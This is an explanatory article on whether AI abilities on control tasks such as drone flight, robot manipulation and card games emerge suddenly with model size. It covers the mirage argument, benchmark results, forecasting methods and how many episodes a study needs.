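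Specialised training can achieve much more if the network doesn't need to be general. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with only 7 million parameters and no general pretraining achieved competitive results on the ARC Prize Foundation's fixed puzzles. Such a network is useful only for the kind of puzzle it was trained on, whereas a fine-tuned language model keeps at least some of its other abilities.

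Giving small and large models the same training doesn't necessarily close the gap between them, since the largest Fara-1.5 model still finished 15 points ahead of the smallest. General tests may also miss abilities that a specialist model has lost, as with the drone model that failed as a commander, so a developer has to test a specialist on every job it will be given.

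## Whether the gap is an emergent ability

When a small model scores zero on a task that a larger one often completes, the ability can seem to "emerge" with size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

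"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, as one example of an emergent ability. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at the smaller sizes and clearly better at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models did not clearly improve until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

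The word "emergent" can carry three different claims:

- The score jumps. It stays near zero, or at the level of guessing, over a range of model sizes and then rises quickly.
- The jump was unpredictable. Nobody could have worked out from the smaller models where it would come.
- Something inside the model changed abruptly. The larger model has a mechanism that the smaller one lacks, not just a better version of the same one.

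A chart of scores against model size can show a jump, and a failed forecast can show that the jump was hard to predict, but neither shows what changed inside the model.

None of the claims implies that a small model could never have the ability. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, while Google's PaLM did better with only 62 billion. They suggest that better training data and changes in design may explain the difference. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon made it work at 11 billion.

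### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so the loss falls as that probability rises.

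The argument starts from the observation that average loss falls smoothly as models grow. As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula

loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−loss)

which also improves smoothly. But an arithmetic test usually gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance of that is p to the power of L, the same compounding that makes long tasks hard.

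The table applies this to an imaginary family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five tokens right | Average number wrong out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 36.8% | 0.9 |
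| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as these models get larger. The share of perfect answers seems to rise sharply at 10 billion parameters, even though nothing special happens to the models at that size.

A short test makes the jump look sharper. On 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and appear unable to do the task. Testing only a few model sizes has a similar effect, because the chart leaves out the models in between.

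Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump, because they give a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score on that question from zero to one. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, the ability seemed to emerge when they counted only perfect answers, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the token changes needed to correct the same answers. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. It had appeared to score zero because the original test had too few problems.

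They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. This figure would be less striking if most of the tests used those two methods anyway. As a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gives each option, and the jumps disappeared.

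The researchers also created apparent jumps in ability on purpose. They trained simple networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, though they do not conclude that emergence never happens. They also point out that about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families give tens of thousands of combinations to search, and some will show a jump by chance.

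### Three replies

One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Many control tasks are similar, since a robot that carries a glass most of the way to the table and then drops it has failed. This is a good reason to keep reporting whole-task success, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model changed abruptly.

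Wei also argues that a smoother score is of limited use if it doesn't help anyone predict the jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were flat, but Wei and colleagues couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, adds that many real tasks require several things to go right, and that researchers often can't tell what those things are until a model has solved the task. This makes it much easier to choose the right smooth measure afterwards than beforehand.

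Barak compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches one metre. A coach can predict the sharp rise by measuring jump height, but with a language model it is hard to know what to measure.

The remaining reply is that some jumps persist when the score is changed. Wei's example is a test of converting text from the phonetic alphabet, where even the loss has a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for MMLU and C-Eval, a comparable exam in Chinese. Accuracy began to rise only once a model's general training loss had fallen below a certain level. This also held for improvements in the Brier score and in the probability given to the correct option. But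 both exams are multiple choice, so a model that hasn't yet learned to answer with a letter would appear to be guessing on all three measures. The threshold could therefore partly reflect learning the format.

Some tasks are also impossible for a small enough network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of its computation. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result shows that a hard limit is possible, but on layers rather than total parameters. A model in a control task can also write down an intermediate result and continue on the next turn, which may let it get around such a limit.

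*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on one measure but improves smoothly on another. Separating claims about task success from claims about changes inside the model resolves much of the disagreement. Whole-task success does jump, which may matter a great deal to users, but the smooth measure is evidence against an abrupt change inside the model.

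### Abrupt changes inside small models

The best evidence of an abrupt internal change comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), a study of attention. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, and each learns which earlier tokens to use. An attention pattern is sparse if only a few of those tokens matter.

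The researchers used the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They chose five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random values. In one test, the model saw a sequence, then the same sequence without its last item, and had to supply the missing item.

The probability of the correct item stayed very low for part of the training, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. The jump came at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. Three other simple language tasks gave similar results.

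To find the cause, the researchers took a copy of the model from just before its performance jumped and replaced the attention patterns of a few heads with those from just after the jump. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the later performance. This is much stronger evidence than a chart of scores because it identifies what changed and shows that the change produced the ability.

A probability can also hide gradual progress, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on a chart. The loss would reveal such a rise, but when the researchers trained small models on artificial puzzles, the loss also stayed level for a long time before falling sharply. One puzzle was to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on three cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately when the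 researchers steered their attention towards the right cells.

These leaps happen during training, at partly random times, so they don't imply a fixed size at which an ability appears. Suppose that 20% of training runs learn a skill at a small size, 60% at a medium size and all of them at a large size. The average score over many runs rises steadily with size. But a developer usually releases one model of each size. In 80% of cases, a chart of three such models would show a clean jump from failure to success, and luck would determine whether it came at the medium or the large size.

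Baherwani and colleagues also found that a model learned different examples of the same task at different times. A score averaged over many examples can therefore rise gradually even if the model learns each one suddenly. Sudden improvements might be even harder to see in a control task that depends on many skills. This is still speculation, because the study covers only elementary language tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

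### A control task with five parts

Schaeffer's argument also applies to control tasks if parts of the task take the place of tokens. Suppose a robot must find a cup, reach it, grasp it, carry it to a shelf and put it down. The five parts are independent, and the robot must get all of them right.

| Success on each part | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

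The success rate on each part rises by 20 percentage points from one model to the next, but the success rate on the whole task rises by 14 points and then by 42. In a study with 20 episodes per model, the weakest model would have a 53% chance of scoring zero, and a score of zero would make the jump look even sharper.

Whether researchers can predict the jump depends on what they measure. Extending a straight line through the first two whole-task scores gives about 30% for the third model. Researchers who had measured the parts, and expected each to reach 90%, would correctly predict 59%.

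A jump in whole-task success can come mostly from improvement in one weak skill that was holding back the rest. If four of five skills are already at 95% and the fifth rises from 5% to 50% to 95%, whole-task success goes from 4% to 41% to 77%.

### Drone-Bench

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports on a real control task split up in this way. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built the benchmark, called Drone-Bench, in consultation with Anthropic. The task is to fly a small drone through an office, find a particular person from a reference photo and follow them. It has five parts:

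- Reconstruct: turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles.
- Localize: work out where the drone is on the map from its camera picture.
- Navigate: plan a route between rooms and fly it.
- Detect: find the person in the video.
- Follow: keep the person in view at a steady distance as they move.

Andon's staff worked with coding agents to produce a solution for each part, and together these solutions completed the whole task on a real drone. A model passes a part if it does at least as well as the staff's solution. The staff are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so this baseline is a reasonable human effort, not the best possible.

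Andon tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Results improved steadily with newer models on all five parts. By mid-2026, the best results were near or past the baseline on four parts, but only about 47% of the way to it on Reconstruct. The 47% compares the quality of the result with the baseline and is not a success rate, so it can't be used in the multiplication above.

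Fable 5, the best model, then tried the whole task on the real drone. It followed a person more closely than the baseline did, but it couldn't get from one room to another, and it flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The parts of this task are not independent, because errors in the model's 3D map carried over into localization and navigation.

Judged only by whole-task success, the results are all failures. If a later model learns to build a good map, it could succeed at the whole task, and the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly. Anthropic expects roughly this and says that the separate scores reveal the gradual progress behind it. Its prediction is plausible but untested, and fixing the map might expose other problems in joining the parts together.

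Drone-Bench also partly answers Barak's point that researchers may not know the parts of a task until a model has solved it. Andon knew the parts of its task because people, with help from AI, had already solved it. Engineers can identify the parts of many robot tasks in the same way, though this is harder for a game whose rules the player has to discover.

An ability also seems to appear earlier when researchers count a model's best run instead of its typical one. In ten runs per part, Fable 5 reached the baseline at least once on four parts, but its average reached it on only three. Across the models, typical runs trailed the best runs by about six months. A large difference is unsurprising because the best of ten runs benefits from repeated attempts, as pass@k does.

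Drone-Bench does not show how ability depends on model size, because its 15 models come from different generations and companies and include no small model from the same family as a larger one. Its results can therefore neither confirm nor rule out emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it, which is when larger models have an ability that smaller models lack.

The models also write software to fly the drone rather than flying it themselves. In an online discussion titled *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, Andon Labs says it considered letting models choose each movement, such as "go forward 3m", but this was much too slow to follow anyone, and the models were "really bad" at it. Good scores on Drone-Bench are therefore evidence of skill at programming a drone, not at choosing each movement. The conditions were easy in other ways too, with slow flights, one office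 and few people.

### Reaching, grasping and finishing

Models did choose each movement in Anthropic's other robotics tests. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The model was not told where the objects were. After every movement, it received pictures of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and replied with seven numbers that specified the next movement.

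Each model made 200 attempts, five at each of 40 tasks. Many of the models never fully succeeded, and the highest success rate was 5.5% (11 attempts), by Claude Mythos Preview. Models improved mostly in the earlier stages of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it, but it also rarely completed the task.

This looks like the start of the five-part example, in which the parts improve before the whole. But Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 and still completed significantly more tasks, because it made fewer mistakes and needed fewer adjustments. Anyone who had used the grasping rate as a smooth measure of ability would have picked the wrong model. A partial score predicts success only if it measures something that success depends on, and a clumsy grasp may not help a model complete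 the task.

A change in the harness produced a larger jump than any new model did. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could move over the gripper camera's image to learn which object was at a given point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). The model itself was unchanged, but the cursor supplied the ability it had lacked to judge where things were.

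Scores on some tasks remained at zero. No model could make a simulated humanoid robot stand up after a fall. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded, even after twenty practice runs, on the harder of two courses that a model had to plan from a map without seeing the robot's progress. A seemingly sudden success may attract the most attention on tasks like these, but without scores for their parts, nobody could tell whether it was sudden.

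Like Drone-Bench, these tests mostly compare generations of frontier models. They show that partial skills can improve while full success stays rare, but they don't show that the improvement comes from model size.

### What a real discontinuity would look like

Evidence of a real discontinuity in control ability would have to rule out the explanations above. A convincing study would need:

- models from one family at many closely spaced sizes, with several training runs at each size, so that one lucky run can't create the jump
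- enough episodes to distinguish a low success rate from zero, since a model that fails 160 times in a row could still have a true success rate of almost 2%
- separate scores for the parts of the task, and a forecast of whole-task success that the larger models then clearly exceed
- the same jump in more than one harness
- for the claim that something inside the model changed, an experiment like the one that transferred attention patterns between copies

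None of the studies covered here meets all of these conditions. The drone study by Park and colleagues comes closest on size, with four Qwen3.5 models that each made 160 flights. Between successive sizes, success rates rose by about 6, 13 and 11 percentage points per doubling in size, which is fairly steady. But the study tested only one model of each size, and there could be a jump between the four sizes. The fine-tuned Cosmos model's results also show that a score of zero at 2 billion parameters was not a fixed limit.

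Baherwani and colleagues repeated their training runs and ran an experiment on the model's internal workings, but their models completed short texts and puzzles and did not control anything.

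## Measuring and forecasting scaling with control tasks

People also use scores on control tasks to argue that size no longer matters where small models match large ones, that only a larger model will help where small models fail, or that small models' scores predict what larger ones will do. Each claim can be true of a particular task, but it depends on assumptions that the scores alone don't establish.

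### When a small model keeps up

To claim that size no longer matters, researchers must first show that the two scores are close, which takes many episodes. If two models both have a true success rate of 50%, researchers would need about 430 episodes per model to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 10 percentage points of each other, whereas the drone commanders flew ten missions at each level.

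The task must also be able to reveal a difference between models. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) tested language models on Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a game where players recruit teams that fight automatically. Some tasks only required applying the rules on the cards, while others required choosing the best play.

| Model | Applying the rules | Choosing the play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 63% |
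| Claude Opus | 92% | 52–53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 44% |

GPT-6 Astra led Gemini Flash by 5 points on the rules and by 19 points on the plays. In log-odds, the two leads are almost the same, at 0.75 and 0.77. The rules tasks therefore did separate the models, but both scored so close to the maximum that a reader could easily conclude the cheaper model was just as good. A turn in the real game also combines dozens of decisions into one plan, so the difference could be even larger in whole games.

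The models must also have had the same preparation and help. Even if all these conditions hold, the result covers only one task, one harness and one time limit. It doesn't show that size has stopped mattering in general, but it is often enough for someone choosing a model for that task, who only needs to know that the extra parameters aren't worth their cost there.

### When a small model fails

To show that size would help, researchers need larger models from the same family that succeed under the same conditions. They would also have to rule out better training, a better harness and clearer inputs before concluding that only size would help. Several small models in the studies above went from zero to frequent success after fine-tuning.

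In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) trained specialist networks with 6.6 million parameters to play the sequel to Amber Eye's card game. The networks choose each action without looking ahead. More training at the hardest difficulty raised the win rate with one character, the Defect, from 3.0% to 8.1%, with no change in the network's size.

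The information a network receives matters even more. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes another specialist for the same game, which receives a detailed description of every card, relic and enemy. Its developers took one character's network and continued training it without the information that identifies these items. It won none of 1,000 games, while a comparison network that kept the information won more than half of its games. Without that comparison, a reader might have attributed the failure to the network's size.

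A larger language model may help without being the best option. The Hearthstone study also tested a specialist that language-model agents had built for the game. It answered 91% of the play tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it received the game's internal data instead of text.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Forecasting works best within one model family, where the training method changes least. The four Qwen3.5 models in the drone study allow a small test. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 6.2% of flights and the 9-billion one in 21.2%. A forecaster could extend that trend to 27 billion parameters and compare the prediction with the actual result of 39.4%.

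A straight line in percentage points predicts 42%, which is very close, while one in log-odds predicts 64%, which is much too high. But the percentage-point line must eventually fail, because it passes 100% at about 640 billion parameters. Two data points aren't enough to determine which line to use.

The starting scores are also uncertain. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 10 of 160 flights, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. That uncertainty alone puts the log-odds forecast anywhere between 43% and 81%. The 2-billion-parameter model can't narrow this range because it scored zero, and the log-odds of zero are undefined. The trend also doesn't hold in the other simulator, where the 9-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter one.

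Forecasting across families is harder because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computing. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a solution in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used about 100 public models and reduced their scores on standard tests to a few underlying abilities. In simplified form, with a single ability S, the method has two steps:

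S = a + b × log(training compute)

log-odds of success on a task = c + d × S

The numbers a and b differ between model families, while c and d are the same for every model on a given task. A forecaster can therefore estimate c and d from weak models of many families, then predict a stronger model's score on the task from its scores on ordinary tests. Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests.

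The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score from Epoch AI, uses a similar idea. It fits a version of the logistic formula to many benchmarks at once, giving each model one ability and each benchmark a difficulty. It can then compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both. Epoch AI calls the method an early attempt.

The trend in such an index can change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. This forecast was over time rather than model size, so it doesn't test whether small models predict larger ones. For an individual control task, the index also leaves out speed and any ability that the task needs but most benchmarks don't measure.

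### SpireClimb

In SpireClimb, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in October 2026, models play Slay the Spire at its easiest and hardest settings by looking at the screen and clicking. Chen reports that frontier models could barely win six months earlier.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these win rates:

| Player | Original, easiest | Original, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
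| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 20% | – |
| Top human players (estimate) | – | 85% | 95% |

The best models now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, so that setting will soon be useless for telling them apart. Most of the other models won almost no runs at the hardest setting, which is roughly what the logistic formula predicts. For Astra, going from the easiest setting to the hardest lowers the log-odds of winning by about 5.5. The same drop would take a model that wins half its runs at the easiest setting down to 0.4% at the hardest. These weaker models could therefore be improving steadily without winning any runs at the hardest setting.

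The sequel came out in 2026, so models' training data contains less about it. Astra's 35% on the sequel suggests that it wasn't just repeating memorised advice about the original, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's.

SpireClimb tests frontier models, so it shows how quickly they are improving at each difficulty but not what a small model can do. Chen and Xie's tiny specialist networks show the same pattern. They won 80% of games at the sequel's easiest level, 72% at level 4, 52% at level 8, 23% at level 9 and 8% at level 10, the hardest. Testing only the easiest and hardest levels would have missed that most of the drop comes after level 8.

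### Losing late and going wrong early

Many losing runs in Slay the Spire end near the top of the tower. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, an article in the Japanese games magazine Automaton, describes an October 2026 paper in which current models played the original game at its highest difficulty. The models struggled most in the second half and died because they played too safely. Too much caution can cause a late loss because a player who avoids dangerous fights also misses the rewards needed for later ones.

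Chen and Xie measured where one of their networks lost. It reached the first of two final bosses in 63% of runs, beat that boss in 64% of those, and then beat the second in 32% of the remainder:

0.63 × 0.64 × 0.32 = 0.13

Improving either of the first two rates by five points would raise the overall win rate by only about one point. Detecting such a small change takes thousands of games, so progress at one stage can go undetected in the final score.

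A run that ends at the final bosses may have gone wrong much earlier. The researchers replayed the whole third act of 125 such losses, 12 times each, with new decisions. In 90 cases, none of the replays won, which suggests that the network had already built too weak a deck in the first two acts. By contrast, a solver that could see the coming random events won both final fights from 79% of the positions that AlphaDefect's network had lost, so most of those decks could still have won with perfect foresight. Both kinds of loss would get a nearly full progress score.

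### The same model at 35% and at zero

Chen and Xie also had GPT-6 Astra play the sequel at its hardest level, and it lost all 11 games. If its true win rate were the 35% that Epoch AI reported, the chance of losing all 11 would be about 1%.

In SpireClimb, Astra saw the screen and could consult the game's wiki. Chen and Xie instead gave it a text description and no wiki, and between decisions let it keep only a note of up to 1,200 characters and its last four comments on its actions. They also ran eight games from screenshots with the wiki available, and Astra lost those too, but they kept no record for checking these games and left them out of their statistics.

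The cause of the difference is unknown, but it can't be model size. In the same 11 games, Astra, the frontier model, reached floor 34.5 on average, slightly further than the 6.6-million-parameter specialist, which reached floor 32.8 and won one game. The two models would look about equal on this test by success rate and progress, but that doesn't mean size is unimportant.

### Learning from practice

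A model's first attempts may also be a poor guide to how well it would play after practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures performance after practice with a little-known card game. The model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the better of its last two games, out of 21 objectives.

To separate learning from initial ability, Epoch AI also runs each model with no practice games:

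learning score = score after eight practice games − score with no practice games

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little sign of learning. A player's deck serves as both health and time, and each point of "fatigue" removes a card from it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points per round, slightly closer to random play (3.5) than to an expert (about 0.6). They also tried few of the available decks, though the choice of deck can roughly double the maximum score. A guide with an experienced player's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not the only problem.

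By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

Epoch AI had also changed the test. It made the instructions clearer in August, and in September it banned a card that GPT-6 Astra had used to bypass much of the game. Still, the learning score compares each model with itself, so an easier test alone wouldn't necessarily raise it. The comparison with people is also rough, because people's learning score compares their first two games with their last two, and they knew the early games didn't count.

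### How quickly a verdict ages

Early in 2026, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who studies AI in games, concluded that language models fail at games. This was well supported at the time, since models could barely win Slay the Spire and had made almost no progress in NetHack. In September, GPT-6 Astra finished Portal and made a widely discussed run in Minecraft.

An LLM also beat NetHack that month. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) describes spending January building a harness by hand and watching models struggle. On September 21, Astra won on its third attempt, using a harness it had written itself.

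Verdicts like Togelius's need a date, a list of models and a description of the harness. Epoch AI, for example, cautioned in its July report that a better set-up might produce stronger play.

But a single success doesn't show that language models are good at games in general. One win in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 84%, assuming the attempts were alike and stopped at the first win. Astra could also consult NetHack's source code, and it played Portal with pauses. Portal, Minecraft and NetHack are old games with a lot of advice online, so success in them may not carry over to unfamiliar games.

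Single demonstrations also don't show how much model size contributes to performance. They show that the best model can do something at least once, but without testing a smaller model with the same harness and number of attempts, we can't tell whether it would succeed too.

### An evaluation that could settle it

A better evaluation would have most of the features needed to test for emergence, including at least four sizes of one model family, repeated training runs, a score for each stage of the task and more than one harness. Chen and Xie's results show why repeated runs matter. They trained three networks to play a character called the Silent, using the same method and changing only the random starting values. Over 1,024 test games, the networks won 114, 28 and 29. With only one network per size, a difference like that could be mistaken for an effect of size.

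The task should have about five levels of difficulty, set before any model plays. Small models should score near the maximum on the easiest level, and large models near the minimum on the hardest. Every model should play each level both with the game paused while it replies and in real time, to measure how much delay lowers scores at each model size. Scores for each stage of the task would show whether a large model's lead comes from one stage or from all of them.

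Even harness settings that look neutral can favour one model. In EBR-bench, having the software condense the conversation at a shorter length raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, a relative shift of about 25 points.

The number of episodes depends on how small a difference the study needs to detect. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number per model is

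n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. For 50% and 70%, this is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 90.

| True success rates | Episodes needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 17% and 20% | 2,600 |

The last row uses the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on the hardest setting of the original Slay the Spire. Ranking the two models on a three-point difference would take thousands of games.

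Giving both models the same starting positions can reduce the number of episodes needed, because some positions are hard for both. If one model succeeds and the other fails on only 30% of the shared positions, about 56 episodes per model are enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one.

Testing four model sizes on five levels, at two speeds and with two harnesses, makes 80 combinations. At 90 episodes per combination, that is 7,200 episodes. Chen and Xie's figures imply a cost of roughly $19 per game for GPT-6 Astra, so the whole evaluation would cost about $140,000 if every model were that expensive, though small models would cost much less.

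Researchers can save money by running more episodes only where the result is still unclear. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) used this approach for matches between language models in ten games and cut the number of episodes by about 62%. Chen and Xie similarly tested a 34.7% win rate for Astra against a 10% one. Each loss is 0.73 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, and each win is 3.47 times as likely. They multiplied these ratios together after every game and planned to stop once the product passed 19 or fell below 1/19. Ten losses in a row were enough to stop in favour of the lower rate. Even after those losses, Astra's true win rate could be as high as 24%.

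The stopping rule and the main comparison need to be fixed in advance. When Chen and Xie tried a short extra round of training, one network gained 2.9 percentage points over 1,024 games, which looked significant on its own (p = 0.018). In a repeat with 2,048 new games, the old network won 251 and the new one 252.

The results would test the three claims. If models of different sizes scored similarly at every level, including those where success was neither rare nor almost certain, size would matter little for that task. If fine-tuning or a different harness let the small model catch up, a larger model would not be the only way to close the gap. The researchers could also test whether small models' scores predict those of larger models by fitting a curve to the three smaller models' scores and publishing a forecast before testing the largest.

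### Horizons, trends and lags

Forecasters usually want to know when a model will be able to do something, so they follow results over time instead of over size. One popular measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

horizon = current horizon × 2^(t/d)

At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the time horizon grows about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the current rate at about tenfold a year and argued from it that artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people in every area, was about three years away. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported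 a doubling time of about 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

METR measures the horizon mostly on software tasks, so it may not apply to games or robots. A person needs two to four hours to play one game of EBR-bench. That was probably well within the leading models' software horizon in July, yet those models scored far below an expert. A person catches a falling cup in less than a second, so a language model that needs three seconds to reply can't do it, however long its horizon is.

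*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. The argument applies to both METR's horizon and Epoch AI's index. Ten points on an index might be a large improvement in one part of the range and a small one in another. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down can therefore depend on the measure.

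Measuring the gap as a lag avoids part of this problem, because it only requires finding when an earlier model reached the same score. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3, the best open model in cybersecurity in October 2026, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index for that field. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so the open model was six to seven months behind.

That lag is not one for small models, since GLM-5.3's predecessor has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop. Prices are a better sign that cheaper models are catching up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. But a lower price can come from better chips or software as well as from smaller models.

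The cybersecurity lag and the price trend were not measured on control tasks, so applying them there would be risky. SpireClimb could provide a direct estimate of the lag if Epoch AI added small models. At the easiest setting, the lag would be the time between the first frontier model to win 90% of its runs and the first model under 10 billion parameters to do the same. Each difficulty would need a separate estimate, since a small model might catch up quickly on easy games but much more slowly on hard ones. In a fast game such as Street Fighter, where a 3-billion-parameter model has beaten larger ones, the lag could be negative.
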